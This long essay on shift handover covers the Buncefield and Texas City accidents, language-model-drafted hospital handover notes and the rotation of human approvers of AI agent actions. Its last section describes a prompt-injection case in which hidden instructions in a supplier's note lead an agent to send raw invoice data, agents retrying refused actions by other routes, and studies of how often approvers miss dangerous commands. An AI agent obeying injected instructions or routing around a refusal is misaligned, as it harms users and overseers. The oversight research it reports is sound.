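The supervisors on duty that night were wrong about which pipeline was feeding which tank. The Competent Authority blames this on poor handover procedures and the layout of the only screen that showed the tanks. Supervisors could see only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack, behind the windows for four other tanks.

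The handover form had space only for the Finaline, and supervisors noted information about the other two pipelines irregularly, if at all. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) explain in *Shift Handover After Buncefield* that handovers concentrated on the pipeline that the depot's own operator, Total, ran. A longer version of the paper adds that the form had no proper section for the busiest pipeline. Supervisors were thus more likely to record deliveries they controlled than those they could neither see nor stop.

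The form also covered only the situation at the end of the shift, not what had happened during it. Supervisors tried to allow 15 unpaid minutes for the handover, but Wilkinson, who took part in the official investigation, found that they usually took about ten.

He also found that all four handovers before the accident came at busy times. On the Saturday, one supervisor worked the day shift alone and covered both the pipelines and the rest of the terminal. One of the earlier handovers involved a supervisor who had worked independently for only six weeks. Twelve-hour shifts often change at seven, so the evening handover may have happened minutes after petrol began to flow into Tank 912. Wilkinson and Lardner report that incorrect beliefs about the pipelines and tanks lasted through more than one shift change at Buncefield, which is the danger they associate with twelve-hour rotas.

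No handover that evening could have mentioned the stuck gauge, because it failed hours later. But a supervisor who knew that UKOP South had been filling Tank 912 since 6.50 could have estimated when it would be full. The flow was 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when it rose to 900 without the supervisors' knowledge. At 550, even an empty tank would be full after about 11 hours, at roughly a quarter to six the next morning. This estimate is rough because the flow could vary, lorries might have been drawing petrol from the tank, and the supervisors had no direct reading of the rate, but it would still have been a reason to check the tank well before five. The supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind themselves when a tank was nearly full.

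### The gauge and the missing padlock

The gauge had stuck 14 times since Tank 912 returned to service at the end of August. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it. They did not always record the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Each shift could treat the problem as solved once the gauge moved again, and a form that covered only the end of the shift gave them no reason to mention it.

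The last defence was an independent high-level switch near the top of the tank. If the petrol reached it, the switch should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. It had a lever for testing, and staff needed to padlock the lever in its working position after each test. TAV Engineering, which designed the switch, did not make this clear to Motherwell, which installed it. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch.

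This was also a communication failure, but it happened between companies 17 months before the accident, and a better shift handover could not have fixed it. Some supervisors also believed that a red emergency button on their screen would close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected the button.

Another alarm, for unexpected changes in tank level, might have helped. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), operators could enter how they expected a tank's level to change, and the gauging system would sound an alarm if it changed differently. Nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that weekend. The Competent Authority describes a similar alarm as a feature of later versions of the system, which the depot had not installed. Either way, the supervisors had no warning that the level was not rising as it should.

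HSE's *Buncefield response* records that the courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. Wilkinson and Lardner emphasise that the people involved in the handovers had followed the depot's normal practice.

### What the two accidents have in common

| | Texas City | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|
| What the incoming shift did not know | Which equipment the night shift had filled, and to what level | Which pipeline was filling which tank |
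| Written handover | One line in a logbook and a procedure with no steps ticked | A form with space for one pipeline out of three |
| Main gauge | Fell while the level rose | Stuck while the level rose |
| Backup | A second alarm that did not work | A switch left without its padlock |
| Time from shift change to overflow | About seven hours | Most of the night |

An incoming operator can normally discover a gap in the briefing by checking the plant, which is why HSE counts cross-checking as part of the handover. In both accidents, a faulty gauge kept the operators from correcting their mistaken beliefs for hours.

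Repairing the gauges would have been a more reliable remedy than improving the handovers. At Texas City, a perfect briefing at six o'clock would not have prevented the later confusion about light and heavy raffinate. At Buncefield, supervisors who knew which pipeline was filling Tank 912 might still have waited for an alarm. But some staff at both sites knew their gauge was unreliable. Operators at Texas City had reported the faulty gauge before the startup, but supervisors decided there was no time to repair it. The most useful item in either handover might have been a warning not to trust the gauge.

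At both sites, the same errors had happened before without causing harm. In 15 of the 19 startups at Texas City between April 2000 and March 2005, liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and only one ended in an explosion. The Buncefield gauge had stuck repeatedly before it led to a fire. Staff therefore had plenty of experience that seemed to show these faults were harmless. A person who takes over approving an AI system's actions could be misled in the same way if they know what is already in progress only from the system's own status reports.

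### The 40 per cent claim

Arguments for better handovers often include the claim that start-up, shutdown and changeover take up less than 5% of an operation's staff time, but that 40% of plant incidents happen then (EHS Today, *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents*, 2019). If that is true, incidents are about 13 times as frequent per hour in those periods as at other times.

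The article attributes the figure to research by "one oil & gas company" but does not name the company, cite a document or say when the research took place. Readers therefore can't check what the company counted as an incident, how many plants it studied or how it measured staff time.

Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how many incidents happen at handover, because it combines three kinds of period without giving the share of incidents in each. "Changeover" may not refer to shifts, since the word can also mean switching a plant from one product or piece of equipment to another. Startups are also dangerous for reasons unrelated to handover. The CSB cites a study in which operators' workload more than doubled when a plant was in an abnormal state. BP itself assessed the Texas City board operator's routine work on three units at 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting any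 startup.

The figure is also based on when incidents happen, but handover errors often cause harm later. The Texas City explosion would count as a startup incident. Buncefield would probably not count as a startup, shutdown or changeover incident, although both the official investigation and Wilkinson and Lardner found that handover contributed to it.

EHS Today makes a stronger claim, also without a source, that half of all incidents in the process industry are related to communication errors at shift handover. Neither figure can be used to estimate the harm from lost continuity.

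### Present guidance

HSE advises that handovers be face to face, both spoken and written, and as long as they need to be, with outgoing and incoming staff sharing responsibility. It also advises employers to base the content on an analysis of what incoming staff need to know, and to involve the staff who will use any new form or log. Involving staff needs some care. At Buncefield, supervisors largely wrote their own handover documents, following local custom, and Wilkinson and Lardner say their involvement was not informed by good practice.

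Wilkinson and Lardner suggest up to 30 minutes for a handover between twelve-hour shifts, with pay for any extra time. They also recommend postponing important tasks and keeping visitors out of the control room until the incoming shift has settled in. The two operators could go through the control screens together, so each can notice the other's wrong assumptions. At Buncefield, that would have meant opening the window for every tank and agreeing on what was filling it.

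The US Department of Energy's 1993 standard would have required the Texas City lead operator to discuss the work with his replacement before giving up his duties, so his departure an hour before the day shift began would have violated it. Wilkinson and Lardner note that Britain's guidance on handover in aircraft maintenance draws on the same standard and on work by HSE and the FAA.

The nuclear industry publishes little about its handovers. Wilkinson and Lardner reviewed practice at British nuclear sites and found it well structured and well documented. After the individual handovers, key staff from both shifts stood around the control desks for about 15 minutes while the incoming shift manager led a discussion of current work and expected events. A similar meeting might have helped at Texas City, but only if the lead operator had still been there. However, the British sites did not give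 riskier handovers extra attention.

In 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also addressed fatigue by setting out limits on working hours. It advised that plant operators should not work more than 14 consecutive days without two days off. BP had no such limit at Texas City, where some operators had worked more than twice that many days in a row.

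### Research since 1992

Wilkinson and Lardner trace most guidance on handover, including NASA's and much of the advice for hospitals, back to Lardner's unpublished 1992 master's thesis. They found little original research after it, but concluded that no more was required and that companies needed to apply what was already known.

Their two cases support the first part of that conclusion, since HSE's advice and the Grangemouth logbooks were both available before 2005. The second part is less convincing. Both men worked for a consultancy that advises companies on such matters, and nobody had measured how much any of the recommended practices reduced accidents in plants. The most relevant experiment tested refinery operators in Durban on a simulator and measured what they wrote down and remembered.

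Little seems to have changed since. The 2020 study of operators who restarted China's Beidou satellite service contains new data on shift handovers, but not from a process plant. Accident investigators still cite the older cases. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City, quotes the agency's report on a fatal naphtha fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo. The report lists Texas City among several earlier incidents that investigators had made public, but this does not show that a shift change played any part in the Toledo fire.

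Logbooks could be a cheaper source of evidence than new experiments. Ross returns to the week of paperwork that Brazier collected on a North Sea platform in the 1990s and points out that it recorded 15 minor incidents besides the human errors. In one, an emergency shutdown valve did not close during a test. Staff had also written down their improvised repairs, such as moving a valve by hand to stop it sticking. Ross's company sells electronic logbooks, but such entries are useful without them. Someone who read several weeks of such entries together could have noticed that the gauge at Buncefield kept sticking, if the supervisors had recorded each time they freed it.

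## Hospital handover notes written by language models

Writing a good handover note takes time, and people leave things out when they are busy or tired. Some hospitals now use language models, programs that generate text, to draft the note from the patient's electronic record. The drafts often follow I-PASS or a similar list, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). A clinician is supposed to correct the draft before the incoming shift relies on it.

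### From the record to the draft

Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University introduced a system that writes nursing handover notes with a language model in October 2024. When a nurse opens a patient's handover form, the hospital's software collects data from nine record systems and sends it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, with a separate instruction for each section of the form (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*).

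| Section | Records the model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Past 48 hours | Each test, its value and normal range, with abnormal values marked |
| Radiology reports | Past 24 hours | A summary of the important abnormalities |
| Surgery | Past 48 hours | The procedure, its times, blood loss and type of anaesthesia |
| Recommendations | The data supplied for that patient | Priorities, monitoring, prevention and anything needing special attention |

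The instructions forbid the model to add values, assumptions or inferences, although it is hard to see how it could recommend anything without making inferences. The nurse then reads, corrects and confirms the draft.

The American hospital company HCA Healthcare built a similar tool, Nurse Handoff, with Google. HCA Healthcare says the instructions direct the model towards details such as medication changes, laboratory results and the patient's response to treatment. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes a screen with the record on one side and the draft on the other. The draft has citations, so a nurse can check where a statement came from.

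### An early test in New York

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 1,600 patients admitted to hospital from a New York emergency department between April and September 2023, with 1,500 for training the system and 100 for testing it.

Simple rules copied test results, vital signs, medications and scan findings from the record. Llama 2, a small model from Meta, wrote the patient's history, possible diagnoses and care plan. Llama 2 could process only a few thousand words at a time, so another model first picked out the sentences most likely to matter. If that model skipped a sentence, Llama 2 could not include it.

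The researchers first scored the notes automatically. The machine-written notes scored higher than the physicians' notes on ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a note shares with a reference note (0.322 against 0.088). They also scored higher on BERTScore precision, which compares meaning (0.859 against 0.796), and on SCALE, which estimates how well the source records support the text (0.691 against 0.456).

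These comparisons gave the model an advantage, because the researchers had edited the reference notes themselves and trained the model on notes edited in the same way. SCALE also lowers a physician's score for adding something true that is not in the record. Three emergency physicians who rated both kinds of note for 50 of the test patients preferred the notes written by physicians on every measure.

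| Average rating out of 5 | Machine-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Choice of content | 4.24 | 4.76 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The three raters had helped design the system, and Freeman identifies Hartman as chief executive and co-founder of Abstractive Health, a company involved in the study. Any bias would probably have favoured the system, which makes the physicians' lead more convincing.

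The physicians rated the notes' safety as if nobody had corrected them. They gave no note the worst rating, for a life-threatening risk. They gave the second-worst rating to omissions in the model-written notes in 13 of 150 assessments and to faulty logic in 11, but never to the physician-written notes for either fault. Because three people rated each note, the 13 assessments could concern as few as five patients. Invented facts were rarer, and the raters considered their risk mild at most.

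Fifty patients are too few to rule out rare life-threatening errors. If one note in 50 contained such an error, a sample of this size would still have more than a one in three chance of including none. The model is also old, because the hospital required its data to stay on site and its hardware could not run anything larger. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what newer models can do.

### Live use and time saved

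Later studies used current patients instead of old records. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) describes a test at NYU Langone in New York, where emergency clinicians on shift assessed I-PASS summaries that GPT-4 had written about 50 patients. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both quality and usefulness. Clinicians raised safety concerns for three patients (6%). They made six comments about omissions, such as relevant medications and laboratory results, and eight disputing the model's account of matters such as the patient's stability.

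The Taiwanese hospitals provide far more data, but mainly on how long notes take to complete. Before the change, in September 2024, nurses took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes per patient's note, depending on the hospital and shift. From October to December they took 1.2 to 2.5 minutes. After adjustment for hospital and shift, each note took 63 seconds less (54 to 73).

Chen and colleagues estimated a total saving of 474 to 981 hours a month by multiplying the time saved per note by the number of patients admitted, but nurses write several notes during each stay. Multiplying a saving of 63 seconds per note by the roughly 109,000 notes a month gives about 1,900 hours. The model cost about $6,400 for the three months, so it would be cheap on either estimate.

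But the comparison has only one month of data from before the change and no hospitals that carried on as usual. The earlier times may include interruptions, since nurses often broke off to attend to patients. Readers also can't tell how long nurses spent checking the drafts. Chen and colleagues report separate times for the model's drafting and the nurses' review, but drafting takes 13% of the total at every hospital, in every month and on every shift. Real measurements would vary more, so the researchers probably split a single measured time by a fixed ratio.

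Nurses edited about 73% of some 327,000 drafts. The rate ranged from 51% to 86% depending on the hospital, shift and month. For each of its three shifts, one hospital's count of edited drafts is the same in October and November, which looks like a copying error. The researchers did not record whether the nurses were correcting mistakes, adding missing facts or changing the wording.

By contrast, Houston Methodist's *From Paper to AI* reports that its AI-generated summaries needed edits less than 5% of the time. The edit rate alone doesn't show whether the drafts were much better than those in Taiwan, staff read them less carefully, or the hospital counted edits differently.

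### Errors prevented

A note that takes a minute less to write may be safer, more dangerous or no different. Chen and colleagues did not measure errors in care or harm to patients, and the clinicians at NYU Langone gave opinions about the summaries but did not report what later happened to patients.

HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) states that a 2025 study of Nurse Handoff indicated an 83% reduction in safety events related to shift handover. The article does not give the number of events, the hospitals involved, the period or the comparison. An 83% reduction could be a fall from six events to one or from 600 to 102. If the count relies on staff's own reports, it has the same weakness as the harm figures from the 32-hospital I-PASS study. HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* (2026) says the pilot involved eight hospitals and more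 than 40 wards, which would be large enough for a proper trial.

The company's claim could be true, but it can't support an estimate of the benefit. Nobody appears to have counted errors after machine-written handovers as carefully as Starmer and colleagues did in their 2014 I-PASS study.

One randomised trial is under way, but it focuses on time. FindATrial's *Intelligent LLM-assisted structured handoffs for inpatient hospitalists* describes a University of Pennsylvania trial in which about 90 hospitalists are assigned either to use a tool that drafts their end-of-rotation handovers or to write them as usual. The researchers will measure drafting time and how exhausted the doctors feel. In April 2026 the registry entry, *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial*, still listed the trial as recruiting, with completion due in July.

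### Unsupported statements and omissions

A model can write something plausible that the record does not support. For example, if a nurse records a temperature of 38.4 degrees at two in the afternoon and nobody takes it again before the evening handover, the model might still write "fever settled this afternoon". During testing in Taiwan, Chen and colleagues' model supplied an average body temperature that was not in the record. They tightened the instructions but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and now display the readings directly. Hartman's team used rules to copy vital signs from the start.

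A model can also leave out important information. Suppose an x-ray on Monday shows a shadow on a patient's lung, and the radiologist advises a CT scan within the week. Nobody books the scan. On Wednesday the drafting software sends the model only the past 24 hours of radiology reports, as the Taiwanese system does, and the model, as instructed, writes "No radiology reports available". An incoming nurse who does not know about the 24-hour limit could reasonably conclude that the patient has had no x-ray.

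The incoming nurse is more likely to catch the invented improvement in the fever, because she can take the patient's temperature or look for the reading behind the statement. The other note gives her no reason to look for Monday's report. Citations do not solve this problem, because they link sentences in the note to their sources, and an omitted fact has no sentence. To be sure that nothing was missing, she would have to read the record. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports that one in five patients arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby Dick*, or 206,000 words. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take almost 14 hours.

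In the experiments with chains of spoken handovers, false information was arguably worse than an omission, but this holds only if the nurse notices the omission. Omissions are easier to notice when the form has a blank space. A language model fills every section with fluent text, which makes them hard to see. The New York raters considered omissions more dangerous than invented facts.

The outgoing clinician is much better placed to notice an omission because she knows the patient, which is why the clinicians at NYU Langone could point out missing medications. But she can catch omissions this way only if she compares the draft with what she remembers instead of skimming it for mistakes.

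### Completeness and consistency

The evidence is mixed on whether machine-written notes are more complete, as developers expect. The New York physicians rated the machine's notes slightly less complete than their colleagues'. Studies of discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, also disagree. *Researchers*, a Healthcare Innovation article on a study of 100 hospital stays, reports that the model's summaries were more concise and coherent than the physicians', but less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that senior doctors there rated the model's drafts more complete. Differences in models and instructions could explain the disagreement.

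There is a stronger case that software makes notes more consistent. When the New York hospital made a standard handover note compulsory in 2023, informal checks three and six months later found that physicians' notes still varied in completeness and quality. Software can fill in the same headings every time, including overnight.

Drafting software can also collect facts that are tedious to look up. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which junior doctors were more likely to rely on memory for information that took longer to check, and made more errors while preparing handovers as a result. The software could prevent some of those errors even if it saved no time.

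### Whether the outgoing clinician still thinks about the case

A nurse who writes a handover note has to decide what matters, and in doing so may realise that nobody has followed up a test or that two findings do not fit together. If software writes the note, she may miss these problems. Reading a plausible draft probably demands less of her than writing one, especially if she is inclined to trust a computer's output, a tendency known as automation bias.

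Nurses using the Taiwanese form used to write their own recommendations in a blank field. The model now drafts the recommendations, and nurses approve or change them. On the overnight shift at one of the hospitals, this took an average of 70 to 77 seconds per patient, including the model's drafting time. The many edits suggest that nurses were not simply clicking "Confirm", but they do not show how much the nurses thought about each patient.

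The time saved could compensate for this, because copying laboratory values into a form takes little thought, and a nurse who no longer has to do it might spend the extra minute talking to the nurse taking over. The Taiwanese study did not measure what nurses did with the time.

None of these studies tests whether drafting software makes the outgoing clinician think less. In the closest study, Bishop and colleagues had people work on an unfamiliar simulated task, with interruptions, and then write a report for a successor. Software combined these reports with an automatic log of the work. Across 13 handovers, the combined version preserved more useful information than either the log or the person's report alone, judging by an estimate of how much searching it would save. But the people's reports contained priorities, lessons and general advice that the log could not supply. Nobody took over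 the tasks, so the experiment does not show how useful that advice was. Beginners may also give more of it than experienced staff.

Bishop and colleagues recommend that software determine the current state of the work and that people add their strategy and warnings, which the final report should keep in their own words. In a hospital, the model would fill in the results and leave the recommendations blank for the nurse to write.

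A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to write notes themselves or to edit drafts, then ask them, without the record in front of them, what might go wrong for each patient overnight. The next morning they could ask the incoming clinicians which problems had surprised them. The Pennsylvania trial includes the random assignment but not the questions. NYU Langone also plans a randomised trial of its draft discharge summaries, which will measure the quality of the notes and the time spent on them.

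Clinicians could also write the note themselves and use software to check it. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes programs that look for missing items in SBAR notes. One had a recall of 0.756 on missing safety information, meaning that it found about three-quarters of the gaps. A language model wrote the 5,000 notes used to train and test the programs, so their gaps may be easier to find than those a tired nurse leaves.

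## Rotating the people who approve AI actions

The hospital software only drafts a note, and a nurse decides what to do about it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, change files or send messages itself. Many agents ask an approver for permission before taking an action with serious consequences.

### What an approver has to know

A request can look harmless to an approver who sees nothing else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles a company's supplier invoices. The user has told it to send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so to spot the problem an approver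 would have to know what the user had forbidden and what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier.

To test how much this knowledge matters, the researchers showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
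|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the steps that mattered linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to four more. Only 20 volunteers used each screen, and malicious requests do not make up half of real ones. Still, an incoming approver whose predecessor tells her nothing, and whose screen shows only the next action, knows as little as the volunteers who approved 55% of the forbidden requests, and can make the same mistakes even when she is wide awake.

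An incoming approver needs to know the agent's goal, the steps it has taken, and what her predecessor refused and why. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit set by those refusals. Someone who took over at that point without hearing about the refusals would have no reason to check. Each change of approver also creates another chance for a refused request to be approved.

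Finally, the incoming approver needs a list of open doubts. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a reviewer receive the evidence, the proposed action and whatever remains uncertain, along with the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. The outgoing approver should also say how she checked anything she calls settled. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. If one of them wrote "checked" in a handover note, the next person might assume that somebody had read the code.

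The approval request rarely includes this background. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of its 290 reports to approval requests that showed people a command but not what it would do to their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

### Fatigue and the power to consent

There are two reasons to rotate approvers, and each calls for a different rota. The more familiar one is fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long periods of overseeing agents wear down the attention and skill the job requires. They propose compulsory breaks and moving people between tasks, including doing the same work without AI. For long-running or high-stakes work, they propose shifts so that overseers can rest. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and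 having anyone who misses one take a break, move to other work or retrain.

These proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on approvers. Mitchell and colleagues explain why shifts would let people rest, but not how one overseer should brief the next. In other writing on AI, "handover" can mean a person taking over when an AI system fails (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026), and "handoff" can mean giving work to AI agents (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

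The other reason to rotate approvers is to keep the power to consent from settling on a few people. If an AI system always needs the same person's approval, that person can hold up one department's work and wave through another's. They are also an obvious target for bribes or threats, and over the years they may come to share the assumptions of the people whose system they are supposed to check. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), regulators often rotate their staff to prevent this. For AI, the paper suggests that organisations rotate the versions of the agents, the partners they work with and the oversight arrangements. There seems to be no published proposal to rotate human approvers to spread power.

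Changing shifts every few hours does little for this second purpose. If the same four people relieve one another for five years, the power stays with them. To spread it, an organisation would have to replace some of the group every few months, losing some experience each time. Rotation also increases the number of people who could be bribed or tricked, and anyone with a doubtful request could wait for the most lenient approver. Requiring two people to agree to the most serious actions would limit each person's power whatever the rota, but it would take more staff and make decisions slower.

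### How many dangerous requests people catch

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran the largest study of approvers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

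The human reviewers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It published the figures in August 2026 while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many of its customers, and it says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. An outside research company recorded the testers' answers, which makes it less likely that Anthropic miscounted, but Anthropic chose the design and the commands.

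The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a destroyed file would not have affected them, and some may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Approvers with something to lose might read more carefully. However, Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people early and late in a session. Testers who had answered 50 requests may have worked faster, read less from the start, or had tasks that produced more routine requests. Habit could also explain the fall, since someone who has approved 50 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too, even if she is rested. Her replacement may form the same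 habit just as quickly.

Even if time on duty caused the whole fall, rotation could keep the catch rate near 17%, but approvers would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. Anthropic's test therefore supports automatic checks on routine commands more than frequent rotation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Independent researchers have found higher rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these.

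Another 35 people in Yan's study set rules in advance, so the assistant asked them about 10.9 actions on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among the people who judged every action. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the people who set rules saw only the kinds of request they had chosen to decide case by case, and Yan assigned some of them after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer requests will make people more careful. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show much about tiredness.

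In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 of these defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. They had seen their results between the two halves, so feedback and practice probably outweighed any tiredness.

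In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Approvers may therefore be poor judges of when they need relief, which is a reason to relieve them on a fixed schedule or after a missed test. A visible failure may keep them alert only briefly. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people.

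| Study | People judging | How common the bad cases were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | One hidden defect in three tasks | 27.8%, then 51.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, description only | 20 | Half of requests | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action judged | 34 | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked history | 20 | Half of requests | 75.8% |

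People caught the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest, which is probably the case closest to real work. The studies differ in many other ways, including how obvious the danger was, so rarity may not explain the result. Experience may also matter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data on deployed agents suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An organisation that rotates such people away may lose their judgement about when to step in.

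### The best length for a shift

Nobody appears to have measured what is lost when one approver replaces another. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should check an agent's work, but not when a different user should take over. Any advice on how or how often approvers should hand over is therefore inferred from hospitals, air traffic control and process plants.

Simple arithmetic at least shows which quantities matter. Suppose that the continuity cost of each handover is *H* extra errors, and that fatigue raises an approver's error rate by *b* errors per hour for every hour on duty. After *t* hours she makes *bt* extra errors per hour, which adds up to *bT*²/2 over a shift of *T* hours. Dividing both costs by the length of the shift gives the extra errors per hour:

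*C* = *H*/*T* + *bT*/2

A longer shift spreads the cost of the handover over more hours but lets fatigue build up. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so −*H*/*T*² + *b*/2 = 0, which gives:

*T* = √(2*H*/*b*)

With invented values of *H* = 2 and *b* = 0.25, the best shift is √16, or four hours.

| Shift length | Handover errors per hour | Fatigue errors per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
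| 1 hour | 2.00 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 2 hours | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 hours | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 12 hours | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

If each handover caused four times as many errors, the best shift would be twice as long, at eight hours. If fatigue grew four times as fast instead, the best shift would be half as long. The best length depends only on the ratio of *H* to *b*, and a rough estimate of that ratio is enough, because a shift half or double the best length causes 25% more of these errors, whatever the values of *H* and *b*.

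The formula assumes that every handover adds the same risk of error, but someone finishing a long shift may brief badly and will have more to pass on. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that each approver arrives rested. Two people who relieve each other every four hours around the clock would soon arrive tired. If the number of requests tires people more than the hours do, managers should measure shifts in requests.

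The steady rise in errors is also an assumption. An approver might do better in her second hour than in her first, as the programmers did after feedback, though Bailey found little sign of such an early weakness among air traffic controllers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) instead assumes that a reviewer is fully reliable for a certain number of requests and then declines steadily to a floor of 20%. If the limit is 25 requests, she reaches the floor at the 65th. Turan did not fit this curve to data from real people, and says that no one has measured a fatigue curve for reviewing agents' actions.

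If fatigue starts to raise errors only after *c* hours, the best shift is longer, and the same calculation gives *T* = √(*c*² + 2*H*/*b*). With *c* = 3 and the values above, the best shift is five hours instead of four.

The difference matters most if *H* is close to zero, as it may be for planned daytime handovers like those in HandiCAP. Under the original formula, approvers would then change almost continuously, which makes no sense because each briefing takes up two people's time. If we assume a period without fatigue, the best time to change approvers is when that period ends.

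Organisations could measure *H* and *b* themselves by varying shift lengths at random, planting test requests that look dangerous but cannot run, and comparing the share that approvers miss just after a handover with the share they miss late in a shift. Hospital researchers cannot plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring approvers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure may lose its value once people work towards it.

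### A handover with a request pending

In an invented example, an agent is moving a mail-order company's customer records from an old database to a new one. At 1.40 p.m. it asks to delete the old invoice table to free disk space, and Nadia, the approver, refuses. At 3.50, ten minutes before Owen is due to replace her, it asks to move the same table to an archive drive.

Before the two talk, Nadia completes a form with fixed headings. Software fills in the steps from a log that the agent cannot edit, and Nadia writes the rest.

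| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Move all customer records. Delete nothing from the old database until the finance team confirms that the invoice totals match. |
| Steps taken | The agent finished copying at 1.15. A comparison at 2.30 found 212 invoices that differ. |
| Approvals still in force | The agent may write to the new database until 6 p.m. |
| Refusals | 1.40: deleting the old invoice table, because finance had not confirmed the totals. |
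| Pending request | 3.50: moving the old invoice table to the archive drive. The disk has enough room until tomorrow evening. |
| Open doubts | The agent reports that the 212 invoices are duplicates, but nobody has checked. The archive drive may delete files after a week. |

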